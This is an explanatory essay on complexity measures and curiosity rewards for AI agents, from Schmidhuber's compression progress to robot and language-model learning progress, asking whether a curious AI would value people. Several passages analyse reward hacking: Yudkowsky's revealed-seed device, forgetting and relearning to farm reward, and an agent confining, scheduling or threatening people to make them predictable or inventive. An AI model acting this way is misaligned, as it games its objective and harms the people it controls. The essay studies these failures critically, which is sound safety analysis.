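Aaronson and colleagues admit that someone has to decide which details are incidental, and they worry that the result might reflect the human eye instead of the coffee. They argue that the choice isn't arbitrary, because particles affect their neighbours, so averaging over neighbours makes physical sense, and because people and instruments detect large features more easily than small ones. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) argues more generally that any measure meant to separate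 regularity from randomness has to start from a chosen coarse-graining. Sophistication is an exception in principle, because its definition picks out the set without any blurring, but it is of little use to engineers because they cannot compute it.

### Events that are simpler than expected

Simplicity theory, which the AI researcher Jean-Louis Dessalles developed to explain what people find worth telling, makes interest a matter of contrast. *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (2012) compares two complexities. Generation complexity, C_w, is the number of bits that the world had to "choose" to bring an event about. Description complexity, C, is the number of bits that an observer needs to pick the event out. The difference is the event's unexpectedness:

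U = C_w − C

Suppose a lottery draws six numbers between 1 and 49. Each number takes log₂ 49, or about 5.6 bits, so every draw has a generation complexity of about 33.7 bits. Most draws also take about that many bits to describe, so their unexpectedness, which is the difference between the two, is near zero. *Emotion in good luck and bad luck* (2011) gives the draw 22-23-24-25-26-27 as an exception. An observer can describe it with 5.6 bits for the first number and a few more to say that the rest follow in order, so its unexpectedness is somewhat less than 28 bits.

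Unexpectedness, U, also gives an estimate of how probable an event feels, 2 to the power of −U. Telecom Paris' *SimplicityTheory* works this out for a five-digit number that repeats one digit, such as 77777. The number takes 16.6 bits to generate and about 3.3 to describe, so U is about 13.3 bits and the event feels like a 1 in 10,000 chance. The chance of getting exactly 77777 is 1 in 100,000, but there are ten such numbers, so the estimate about matches the chance of getting any one of them.

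The description depends on who is looking. An ordinary draw would be very simple to someone who recognised her own phone number in it.

*Role of Simplicity in Creative Behaviour* (2016) turns the theory into a rule for action, which is to choose whatever will maximise unexpectedness. It contrasts this with Schmidhuber's view that interest depends on how fast the observer's compression is improving. An agent following the rule would find no unexpectedness in a typical stretch of static, which takes as many bits to describe as to generate. It would also find none in the resident who follows a timetable, once it knew the timetable. The free resident would be dull on most days too, but she would become interesting if she went walking ten days in a row while gardening was her favourite activity. Each walk has a probability of 0.1, so ten in a row take about 33 bits to generate but only a few to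 describe, as "she walked every day".

The agent couldn't get the same effect by ordering her to walk. Generation complexity is the complexity of the simplest cause that could have produced the event, and an order is a very simple cause. The walks would be unexpected only if the agent had left her free to do something else. This is a better argument for freedom than the one from surprise, but it applies only to coincidences, so a free person who lived an ordinary, varied life would score almost nothing.

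### Structure that a limited observer can find

Sophistication fails for coffee partly because it sets no limit on how long programs can run. Aaronson suggested adding a limit, and Finzi and colleagues have since built a measure on that idea, called epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity), and tested it on neural networks.

The definition starts with all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data within a time limit, T. Each program has a length, and each leaves some bits of the data that it cannot predict. Finzi and colleagues choose the program P with the smallest total:

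length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(data))

The winning program's first term is the epiplexity of the data. Its second term is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer. Suppose one program is 100 bits long and leaves 900 bits unexplained, while another is 300 bits long and leaves 500. The second wins because its total is 800 bits rather than 1,000. If no other program does better, the data has an epiplexity of 300 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 500. A repeating pattern has almost no epiplexity. Neither do coin tosses, because a tiny program that treats all outcomes as equally likely does as well as any other.

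The time limit matters most for codes. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string that looks random. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and the key are short. But an observer who lacks the key and has limited time cannot tell the string from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for this observer, the string has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

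Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of two methods adds up how far the network's error is above its final level during training. If the error falls steadily from 2 bits to 1 bit per symbol over the first 1,000 symbols and then stops falling, the network has learned about 500 bits of structure. The other method is more rigorous but usually two to ten times slower.

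One test used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The networks received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15 they soon predicted it perfectly, so there was little structure to learn and little randomness. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short, so a rule's length is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from its results.

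In another test, the networks learned from records of chess games. Some saw the moves first and then the final board, while others saw the board first and had to work out the moves. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. Networks trained on it were later much better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures only the amount of structure and doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

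They also compared web text, chess games and small images. The text had the most epiplexity and the images had the least, even though the images contained the most total information. More than 99 per cent of that information was random detail, such as exact pixel values. In estimates for much larger datasets, encoding images in larger, more meaningful units than raw pixels raised their epiplexity considerably, so the choice of scale matters here too.

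A more powerful observer usually finds more structure, but not always. In another experiment with rule 54, networks with little computing power learned about the patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, a network could simply apply the rule repeatedly, and the estimated epiplexity suddenly dropped. Finzi and colleagues think this is unusual. Something similar might happen with natural data if an observer could simulate the underlying physics, but they expect that to take more computing power than any real observer could have. Still, people who are rich in structure to today's systems would not necessarily remain so to every more capable one.

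Epiplexity would be awkward to use as a reward. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method of estimating it gives a low-compute signal for each batch of training data, and a curious agent needs a reward far more often than once per training run. Epiplexity also would not separate the four sources, because each can be described by a few lines of code plus randomness. A real person would presumably score much higher than the free resident, but a good novel might too.

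### Do humans emit more information than rocks?

The claim that humans emit more information than rocks is true or false only once someone specifies who is observing, at what scale, and with how much computing power. An engineer might hope to base a curious agent's concern for people on this claim, but would need to specify all three first.

A detector that recorded every photon, or particle of light, would collect more unpredictable bits from a boulder than from a person if the boulder were larger and just as warm, because it would give off more heat radiation. An observer across a field who noted their locations once a day would get new bits only from the person. An observer far enough away would see neither of them.

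The answer can also depend on the observer's knowledge and computing power. An agent that has followed someone's routine for twenty years might learn more from an unfamiliar mineral than from another day of it. An encrypted phone call sounds like static unless the observer has enough computing power to decode it.

Fae Initiative's *Possibility Space Ethics* (2025) proposes a "universal scale-free ethics" based on information theory, meant for humans, AI systems and other spacefaring civilisations. Of the measures discussed here, sophistication comes closest to working without a chosen scale or limit on computation, but it is uncomputable and hardly distinguishes cream swirling through coffee from cream fully mixed in.

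An engineer could fix all three by specifying an observer like the networks of Finzi and colleagues, which takes words as input and has a realistic computing budget. People would then very probably score higher than rocks, because people write. But the engineer would have favoured people by choosing words as the scale, and the score would still not depend on how the writers lived. The web text in that experiment would have the same epiplexity if everyone who wrote it had since died. Living writers could add to the epiplexity by writing more, since larger datasets usually have more of it, but they could do so in captivity.

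## Rewarding better compression: Schmidhuber's theory of interestingness

A measure of complexity can give people a high score even when an agent has nothing left to learn about them. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of interestingness, the agent is rewarded for learning. It keeps a record of everything it has observed, looks for shorter ways to write the record down, and earns a reward for each bit it saves. Such an agent would be interested in people for as long as it kept finding new patterns in what they did.

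### From errors to improvements

Schmidhuber first rewarded agents for prediction error. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he dates that work to 1990 and calls it optimistic, because it assumed that the agent's model would improve wherever its errors were large. Errors never go away if they come from noise or from patterns that are too hard for the model, so in his 1991 follow-up papers he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead.

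One of the 1991 agents had a second network that learned to predict how much the first would change through learning. Noise gave the first network wildly varying targets but hardly changed its settings in the long run. The second network therefore learned to predict little change from noise, and the agent lost its reason to keep watching it. Between 1997 and 2002 Schmidhuber worked on a system with two modules that bet against each other on the results of small programs. Either module could refuse a bet, and the loser paid the winner, so a module gained only from patterns that its opponent hadn't learned.

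To save computing time, all these systems measured progress on only part of the agent's experience, whereas the general theory uses all of it. Schmidhuber (2010) lists the theory's four components in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*: a model of the world, a learning algorithm that improves the model, a reward that measures the improvement, and a separate reinforcement learner that looks for actions likely to bring more of that reward.

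### Beauty and interest

The theory treats learning as compression. If a model predicts most of what happens, the agent needs to store only the model and the exceptions. Newton's law of gravity takes a few symbols to write and shortens the record of every falling apple. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery* (2007), Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large improvement in compression.

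In this theory, the more briefly an observer can describe something, the more beautiful it is to them. Someone who has seen many faces remembers a prototype and has to store only how a new face differs from it. A symmetrical face, or one close to the prototype, takes few bits to store and so looks beautiful. Schmidhuber thinks this is why many people prefer faces like the one they see in the mirror every day. He excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, or of a song that recalls a first kiss, because he counts those as external rewards.

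Interestingness is the speed at which something is becoming more beautiful, or in mathematical terms the first derivative of beauty:

interestingness = bits saved on the description ÷ time taken to save them

A beautiful thing can therefore be dull. A song the listener has just heard ten times leaves nothing to learn, and a song in a completely unfamiliar style may sound like noise. A song is interesting when it has a pattern the listener is about to catch. Schmidhuber suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is harder to hear, and that people who have studied its principles tend to like it more. Berlyne's finding that people prefer moderate complexity fits this account, but Schmidhuber says there is no single ideal mixture of the expected and the unexpected, because the best mixture depends on what the observer knows and how fast the observer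 can learn.

The agent's reward for a step of learning is:

r_int = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

Here C is the number of bits needed to write down the model and everything in the history that the model fails to predict. Both models have to be scored on the same history. Otherwise an agent that walked from a noisy room into a dark one would seem to have learned something just because its latest observations were easier to predict.

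### A saving that the agent collects once

Schmidhuber's example of data that only look random is the decimal expansion of pi. Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 digits of it without knowing what they are. If all ten digits are equally likely, each takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the record takes 3,322 bits. Counting which digits tend to follow which doesn't shorten it. Then the agent finds a 400-bit program that calculates pi, and the reward is 3,322 − 400 = 2,922 bits. The next day another 1,000 digits arrive, but the agent's model already predicts them all, so the model doesn't change and the reward is zero.

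To get more reward, an agent has to work out where the next unknown pattern will be. Schmidhuber imagines a world of red and blue boxes, where every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. The agent gets little further reward from a box it has already studied, but it can learn a simple policy of opening the next unopened red box.

The agent already knows which of the four types of source it is watching, so it can save at most the number of bits it still has to learn. Static offers 0 bits and the clock at most 2. The resident under a timetable offers at most 14, all in the first week. The free resident offers up to 2 bits for the first favourite and about 1.58 for each change, or about 21 bits over a year. Over ten years, the free resident offers nearly 200 bits, while the resident under a timetable still offers at most 14. The agent would get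 bored with static and a fixed routine, but it would keep coming back to the free resident.

Unfortunately, the agent gets more reward from people whose lives keep changing in ways it can learn, whether or not they chose the changes. An authority that drew up a new random timetable every Monday would supply up to 14 bits a week, about forty times as much as the free resident.

### What Schmidhuber expects of curious machines

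Schmidhuber's predictions about how AIs will treat people are less comforting than the idea that a curious AI would protect them. *Falling Walls*, his 2017 essay in Scientific American, predicts that life will go on fascinating some AIs, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". He expects most AIs to turn to space, since less than a billionth of the sun's light reaches the Earth's biosphere. He predicts that they will build self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt and transform the solar system, then the galaxy. He expects humans to play no significant part in this, and he is content with that. He sees human civilisation as an important step towards higher complexity, but not the last one.

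He sounded warmer in an interview that December, The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He said AIs in general would be "super interested in us" and in their own origins until they understood life and civilisation, after which they would care more about one another and emigrate. In another interview from around that time, BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he didn't mention any fascination with people. He said superintelligent AIs would be interested mostly in other superintelligent AIs, much as frogs are interested in other frogs, because beings pay attention to those they can work with or compete against.

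In both interviews, Schmidhuber offers the reassurance that being smarter than frogs or ants doesn't make people want to exterminate them. But he also told The Hindu that humans have wiped out many species by accident. AIs that were transforming the solar system could do the same to humans without any hostility.

He had been blunter in a 2011 email exchange, published as *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. He wrote that attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", because many users will give their AIs goals that conflict with human ones. He didn't suggest that curiosity would protect people. He predicted that competition for resources would decide which goals spread, and that the survivors would define in hindsight which values were good.

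In these sources, Schmidhuber is optimistic mainly because he expects AIs to be far from people and to share no goals with them that they would fight over. He thinks curiosity gives people at most a temporary advantage, whereas Elon Musk later claimed it would make an AI protect them. Schmidhuber's view fits his own formula better than Musk's does. Once an agent can no longer shorten its record of human life, human life gives it no reward. That could happen long before people become predictable. An agent that knows the free resident's habits still faces about 1.36 bits of uncertainty a day, but it cannot compress those bits, so it has no reason to watch.

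### The revealed seed

Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk live, and its report mentions a robot bored by a dark room and an artist who could supposedly capture Barack Obama's face in five lines. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, he also proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI, since it would lead the AI to do science and make art. The live coverage doesn't mention the moral claim.

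Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, objected in the question period. He retold the exchange in *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said that science does help an AI compress what it observes, but a much better way is to build something that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The stream looks like noise until the AI gets the key, and then the AI can describe the whole stream in a few symbols. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the objection in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, using a pseudorandom generator, whose short secret key is called a seed.

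Suppose the agent builds a device that emits 10,000 bits a day. The agent knows the program inside the device but not the seed, which is 128 bits long and changes daily. During the day it has to store all 10,000 bits as they come. At midnight the device displays the seed, and the agent can replace the day's record with those 128 bits:

10,000 − 128 = 9,872 bits saved

The device gets a new seed each day, which yields another 9,872 bits of reward for the agent. Over 30 days that comes to about 296,000 bits, roughly 187,000 times the reward from the free resident's change of favourite, which is at most 1.58 bits. Her change yields more, about 50 bits, if the agent uses out-of-date odds all month and re-encodes the record only at the end, because the correction then applies to all 30 days at once. The device still yields about 6,000 times as much.

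A real person would surely offer the agent more than the free resident does, but at most slightly more than the device on a record of 10,000 bits. Such a record can't shrink by more than 10,000 bits, and the device already provides almost 99 per cent of that saving. Richer senses wouldn't give people much advantage over the device either. Schmidhuber estimates that human senses deliver about 100,000 bits a second. A device that filled such a channel for a day would emit 8.64 billion bits, and the agent could save all but 128 of them. People could offer a larger saving only through a discovery that also shortened older records, as Newton's law did for records of apples that had already fallen, and the agent could make that saving only once.

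Yudkowsky and Soares accept that keeping people around to produce science and art would satisfy the agent far better than watching static, but they argue that it is not the best way to satisfy it. Arbital calls this problem an unforeseen maximum. A designer thinks of several things an AI might do with a goal, sees that the highest-scoring one is pleasant, and concludes that the goal is safe. The AI considers more options, including one that scores higher and that the designer would hate.

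The objection assumes an agent that can build devices and plan for long-term reward. An agent confined to a video game couldn't do this unless the game contained such a device. The objection also assumes that compression progress makes up most of the reward. Schmidhuber describes curiosity as a help in solving external problems when external reward is rare, and openly sets aside the possibility that it might "kill the cat". The objection is therefore much stronger against using compression progress as an AI's main goal than against using it as a small bonus for exploration.

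### Would the agent fall for its own trick?

An agent can't surprise itself with a seed it chose, because the seed would already be in its record and there would be nothing to save at midnight. That is why the objects in Arbital's account generate their own secrets. The device could take its seed from random electrical noise and hide it until the end of the day. The agent would then know that a saving was coming, but couldn't compress the bits any sooner. It would still get the reward, because the formula compares two models regardless of whether the agent expected the improvement. In fact, Schmidhuber's agent is supposed to look ahead for improvements, and a device with a hidden seed is a red box that provides a new one every day.

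A more powerful computer might find the seed without waiting, but a machine that tested a billion billion seeds every second would need about ten trillion years to try all 2¹²⁸ of them. If the agent became faster, a 256-bit seed would again be too long for it to find and would require only another 128 bits a day. An agent with unlimited computing power could compress everything perfectly as it arrived, so no device could fool it. But its model could never improve, so it would get no reward from people or physics. Schmidhuber's theory requires an observer with limited computing power, and the trick works on any such observer.

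Including computing time makes little difference. One of Schmidhuber's versions of C adds the logarithm of the program's running time, so halving the time lowers C by one bit. If regenerating the day's output took a million steps, the running time would account for about 20 bits out of 9,872.

Schmidhuber often writes that the reward is for "previously unknown" regularities, which suggests a stricter rule. A designer could reward only improvements in the general program, not new settings of a program the agent already has. The device would then yield a reward at most once, when the agent first learned how the generator worked. However, the free resident's new favourite is also just a new setting of a known program, so the rule would remove her 1.58 bits as well. The agent could also keep earning rewards by building generators with new designs. Arbital predicts more generally that an AI denied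 its favourite option will often move to a similar one that the rule fails to cover.

The betting system of 1997–2002 might resist the trick better. One module could hide a seed and win bets on the device's output, but the other could learn to refuse such bets. Since each module's gains are the other's losses, revealing seeds could never increase their combined reward. This protection requires an opponent that is equally capable and doesn't know the seed, and it gives neither module any particular reason to bet on people.

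### Testing the agent on data it cannot choose

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) proposes the most thorough fix. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. The agent can train on whatever it likes, but it is rewarded for its progress on a fixed set of test data, the sealed audit, which it can neither choose nor alter. If the model's error on the audit goes from 3 bits to 2.6, back up to 2.7 and then down to 2, the rewards are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.7, which add up to the total improvement of 1 bit. Without the negative rewards, the agent could keep earning reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing.

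In their experiments, models learned 24 families of grid puzzles mixed with 8 families of pure noise. When prediction error was rewarded, half of the training went on noise, compared with 22 per cent under the audit. The audited model was only slightly more accurate on the puzzles than one that chose its families at random, scoring 0.387 against 0.376. Scoring progress on data that the agent had selected overstated the real improvement about fortyfold. The history in Schmidhuber's theory has a similar weakness, because the agent's own actions determine what goes into it.

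A sealed audit would defeat the device, because the test doesn't include the device's output. But it would also limit the total reward, since error can't fall below the level of the noise. If the audit consisted of records of human life, the agent would study them until it could learn nothing more from them, and it would gain nothing from people continuing to live. The designers could add fresh observations of people every day, but that would break the seal, because an agent with power over people could influence the observations. Putting the free resident under a timetable would cut the error in predicting her from 1.36 bits a day to zero and earn the agent a reward. Mittal and Gupta warn that their guarantee concerns honest measurement of progress and doesn't show that an agent is safe.

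Schmidhuber doesn't appear to have answered the revealed-seed objection in print, and Yudkowsky's accounts of the exchange don't include a reply. Schmidhuber has since revised the theory in another direction. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, point out that an agent can measure compression progress only after it has done the learning, but needs a forecast to choose what to study. They redefine interestingness as a rule of thumb for predicting future compression progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, prove that the expected progress depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was. Their proof concerns the compression of a single piece of data, but an agent that applied the same rule to sources in the world would probably find a device very interesting if it had produced a breakthrough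 every midnight.

The position paper also calls for AI systems that no longer depend on people to create or filter their data. It recommends building synthetic environments in which a system can keep learning without human help.

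## Rewarding learning progress: robots, and agents that watch others

In its general form, Schmidhuber's compression reward makes an agent re-encode everything it has ever observed. Robotics researchers have used something cheaper. The robot keeps a list of its recent prediction errors, and its reward is the amount by which they have fallen:

learning progress = average error a while ago − average error now

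Once the robot has mastered a task, both averages are close to zero, so the reward is too. Noise produces no reward either, because errors that stay at 2 bits give 2 − 2 = 0. The robot earns a reward only while practice is improving its predictions. People seemed to follow a similar signal in the guessing game with the cartoon monsters. Hou and colleagues cite that finding as their reason for trying learning progress in artificial agents.

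For the four sources, the measure gives these results:

| Source | Daily error before learning | Daily error after learning | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 2 bits | 2 bits | None |
| Clock | At most 2 bits | 0 bits | At most 2 bits, once |
| Resident under a timetable | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits, once |
| Free resident | 2 bits at first, about 1.90 after each change of favourite | About 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits, then 0.54 every 30 days |

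The 1.90 is calculated from what the agent knows just after a change. Until it finds out which activity is the new favourite, it gives the old favourite a probability of 0.1 and each of the other three a probability of 0.3.

The agent has more reason to return to the free resident than to one on a fixed timetable, though it would also have a reason to return to the second resident if an authority kept changing that timetable.

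### Comparing like with like

A robot rewarded for making fewer errors than before would often get rewards without learning anything. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, describe a robot that switches from gripping an object, where it makes many errors, to something easier. Its average error falls only because the task has changed, but it still gets a reward.

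The Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity algorithm measures a robot's progress separately for each kind of situation, and the robot works out the kinds for itself. At first, the algorithm treats all the robot's experience as one region. When a region has collected about 250 examples, the algorithm splits it in two so that the outcomes within each part are as similar as possible. For example, it might separate actions with a high-pitched sound from actions with a low-pitched one. Each region has its own predictor and list of errors.

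To measure progress in a region, the algorithm averages the latest 26 errors there and compares that with the average from 15 attempts earlier. If the average has fallen from 0.40 to 0.30, progress is 0.10. Before each action, the robot lists possible actions, finds each one's region, and picks the action whose region has been improving fastest. About a third of the time it acts at random instead, which lets it detect when a region it had rarely tried starts to improve.

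Oudeyer and colleagues first tried this on a simulated robot with wheels, a loudspeaker and a toy that reacted to sound. Some pitches made the toy move at random. Others made it jump to the robot, so the distance between them was always about zero. A third group made it stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump, which had an easily predicted result. Then it moved on to the harder problem of predicting how its driving changed the distance, and it rarely used the pitches that made the toy move at random. It learned the harder problem about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that always acted at random.

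### The robot dog and its toys

In the Playground experiment, the researchers put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, swing a front leg and crouch to bite, but it couldn't walk. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. It had no information about how its movements and sensors were connected.

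In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, its interests developed in this order:

1. acting at random
2. looking around
3. biting in all directions
4. bashing, without looking at either toy in particular
5. looking around one of the toys as it went in and out of view
6. biting the toy it could bite
7. bashing the toy it could bash

Looking involves fewer settings than biting, and biting fewer than bashing, so the robot was moving from simple activities to harder ones. Nobody had programmed it to bite or bash a toy successfully. Each run took most of a day, so the researchers also ran 200 simulations. In all of them, the robot had a period when it regularly bit the toy successfully, and in 78 per cent it had one when it regularly bashed the toy successfully. In 34 per cent it went through the whole sequence, looking around first and then progressing from aimless to well-aimed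 biting and bashing.

Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) extended the experiment in *Discovering communication* by adding a second AIBO, which they called the adult. It imitated the first robot's sounds in a lower voice, but only if the first robot was looking at it. The first robot's camera could not distinguish the adult from a toy. After phases of biting and bashing, the first robot spent its time making sounds at the adult and listening to the replies.

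This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that curiosity leads to an interest in others, since the robot had no drive to communicate. But the robot turned to the adult last because the adult's replies were harder to predict than the toys. A sound can vary in pitch and length, while a bite either works or doesn't. Oudeyer and Kaplan call such sources of learning "progress niches" and note that they gradually disappear as the learner comes to predict them, so the robot would presumably have become bored with the echo too.

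Neither experiment could show whether the robot would have looked after the things that interested it. The robot chose each action only for its immediate reward, and the toys came to rest before it acted again, so nothing it did affected what it could learn later.

### Do curious agents watch living things?

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest existing test of whether a curious agent pays attention to living things. The paper starts with the example of an infant on a playground bench who soon tires of a motionless ball and a merry-go-round, watches the leaves rustle for a while, and ends up playing peekaboo with a parent.

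The agent sits in the middle of a virtual room and can only turn. Each quarter of the room contains a different kind of behaviour, and the agent can see only one at a time. In the main version, one sphere stays still, one moves back and forth, and one wanders at random. The fourth quarter has a sphere, or a pair of spheres, that moves like something alive. It may visit objects, chase another sphere, imitate another sphere, or play peekaboo by hiding when the agent stares at it. Each of these four lifelike behaviours has a fully predictable version and a partly random one. The spheres have no faces, so the agent can tell them apart only by how they move.

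The reward compares two versions of the agent's model on the same observations:

r_int = L(older model) − L(current model)

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts. If the older model has a loss of 5 and the current one a loss of 3, the reward is 2. Random movement gives no lasting reward because the two models soon predict it equally badly, and neither does back-and-forth movement, which both soon predict equally well. The older model is a running average of all the earlier versions. At each update, each of its settings becomes 99.95 per cent of its old value plus 0.05 per cent of the current model's value.

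Using the same observations for both models affects the reward when the free resident's favourite changes. The agent's error then rises from 1.36 to 1.90 bits a day before it falls again. The robot dog's algorithm gives a negative reward for the rise, so the dog would tend to leave her just when there was something new to learn. It would come back only if its random actions showed that the error was falling. Over a year the rises would cancel the later falls, leaving only the 0.64 bits from the first month. Under Kim and colleagues' formula, the current model adapts to the new favourite before the older one does, so the agent can earn up to about 0.54 bits a day after each change, until the older model catches up.

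Kim and colleagues gave the same agent several other kinds of curiosity. In the table, the middle column gives the time spent watching the lifelike sphere for each minute watching noise. It uses estimates from a statistical analysis of 371 runs, for a sphere that visits objects in a fixed order. The last column counts the behaviours for which noise captured the agent's attention in a room where the other three spheres moved at random.

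| What the agent was rewarded for | Minutes on the lifelike sphere per minute on noise | Behaviours for which noise captured the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Progress since a running average of past models | 3.04 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress since the previous model | 0.88 | 0 of 8 |
| Nothing (it turned at random) | 0.80 | 0 of 8 |
| Random network distillation | 0.27 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.10 | 7 of 8 |
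| Prediction error | 0.01 | 8 of 8 |

The estimates are rough, but the kind of curiosity clearly mattered a great deal. The agent rewarded for prediction error hardly looked at the lifelike sphere, for the same reason that other agents got stuck on the noisy television. Rewarding progress since the previous model didn't help much either. The current and previous models were usually so alike that the agent got almost no reward, and for seven of the eight behaviours it divided its attention much as if it were turning at random.

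Watching the lifelike sphere also improved the agent's predictions. In the room with three noisy spheres, the agent using the running average predicted the lifelike sphere almost 14 times as well as one that turned at random, measured by the inverse of final loss. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues showed similar moving robots to 12 adults, who also preferred the lifelike ones, but the researchers consider the group too small for firm conclusions.

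The agent's interest often came in an early burst and faded as its predictions became accurate. This was inevitable because the lifelike spheres followed scripts, which limited how much there was to learn about them. A wind-up toy that moved in the same way would have attracted just as much attention. The agent could only watch the spheres, not help, harm or confine them, so the experiment offers no evidence that an agent would protect what it likes to watch.

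### Learners that keep changing

Real people keep learning and don't follow a script, which is the best reason to think they could interest a curious agent for a long time. By the time the agent could predict someone's behaviour, that person might have learned something new, perhaps from the agent itself. The free resident is too simple a stand-in to learn in this way.

A responsive partner seems to help a curious agent learn. *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023) put a simulated infant in a room with two balls and a caregiver. The infant developed social, play-like behaviour without outside reward. When the caregiver's actions depended more closely on the infant's, the infant learned to make better predictions about difficult situations.

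*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) shows how much novelty learners can create for one another. Two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders got a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers got the reverse. The agents could also lock objects in place so that the other team couldn't move them.

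At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after that. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were using the locked ramps to climb onto boxes, which they then rode to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

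None of these agents had a reward for curiosity. When the researchers rewarded agents for novelty instead, the agents moved boxes around a lot if the reward counted only the boxes' positions, but much less if it took in fuller information about the scene. Practice at hide-and-seek also prepared agents slightly better than novelty-seeking did for most of five new tasks. So other learners can set an agent problems that it would not find by exploring alone. A curious agent that watched the game would have had something new to learn at each of the six stages.

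The experiment also gives a reason to value freedom. When Baker and colleagues varied the surroundings less from game to game, fewer strategies emerged. People with few materials and few places to go would probably also run out of new ideas sooner. An agent that wanted to keep learning from people would then have a reason to leave them plenty of options, even if a resident who made choices by rolling a die was just as hard to predict.

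But the new strategies in hide-and-seek came from competition inside an enclosure. The agents lost 10 points if they strayed too far outside an 18-metre square, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the game would produce more than six strategies. A curious agent could likewise make people inventive by threatening them, or by giving them a large and interesting enclosure.

The other learners don't have to be human. All the players were AIs, and in the reported experiments they shared a single set of learned settings, so each agent played against copies of itself. People would also be slow partners. Someone who played one game a minute without sleeping would need more than 700 years to play 380 million games. An agent looking for other learners might well prefer AIs, and Schmidhuber expects superintelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another.

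### Learning progress in language models

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that language models, though trained on human writing, choose different goals from people when they direct their own learning. Researchers who want a language model to follow its learning progress have therefore tended to build that behavior in.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, did so with a small language model in a text-based world of plants and animals. The agent had 25,000 goals to choose from, about 20,000 of them impossible. For example, it could not grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needed water to grow plants first. Only about 25 goals were of the hardest kind, growing a carnivore.

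The agent used a second copy of the language model to predict its chance of success at each goal. It compared the current prediction with one from an earlier version of that copy, and usually chose goals in proportion to the difference. It soon chose impossible goals less often because their chance of success stayed at zero. The copy also learned to represent similar goals in similar ways, so practice at one goal changed the estimates for others like it. The agent reached a success rate of at least 90 per cent on every kind of goal. The only other method tested that did as well relied on experts to sort the goals into groups, and that method learned faster.

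Gaven and colleagues count a loss of skill as progress too, so a fall in the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.6 leads to as much practice as a rise from 0.2 to 0.5. This makes sense for an agent that needs to keep up old skills, and it would lead an agent to return to a person it had begun to misjudge. But if the measure were used as a reward, an agent could earn it by forgetting and relearning the same thing. Mittal and Gupta closed this loophole by making losses count as negative.

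*RetroAgent* (2026) closes it in another way. A language model agent gets an intrinsic reward only if its estimated progress on a task beats its best earlier result. If the best so far is 0.5, an attempt that reaches 0.7 earns 0.2 even if it fails the task, and a second attempt at 0.7 earns nothing. The agent therefore can't gain reward by getting worse. But both systems measure how well the agent does at its own tasks, so people would matter to the agent only if a task involved them.

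These methods change the model's internal settings as it learns, which is slow. Language models can also learn within a prompt, the text they are given to read. After a few examples of a pattern, they predict the next one better without any change to their settings. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, examined whether this faster kind of learning could supply the reward. Their formula compares the model's predictions of everything that happens later, with and without today's observation in the prompt:

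r_int = Σ [log₂ p(later observation, with today's) − log₂ p(later observation, without today's)]

Suppose there are three later observations, and including today's observation raises the probability of each from 0.25 to 0.5. Each contributes 1 bit, so the reward is 3 bits.

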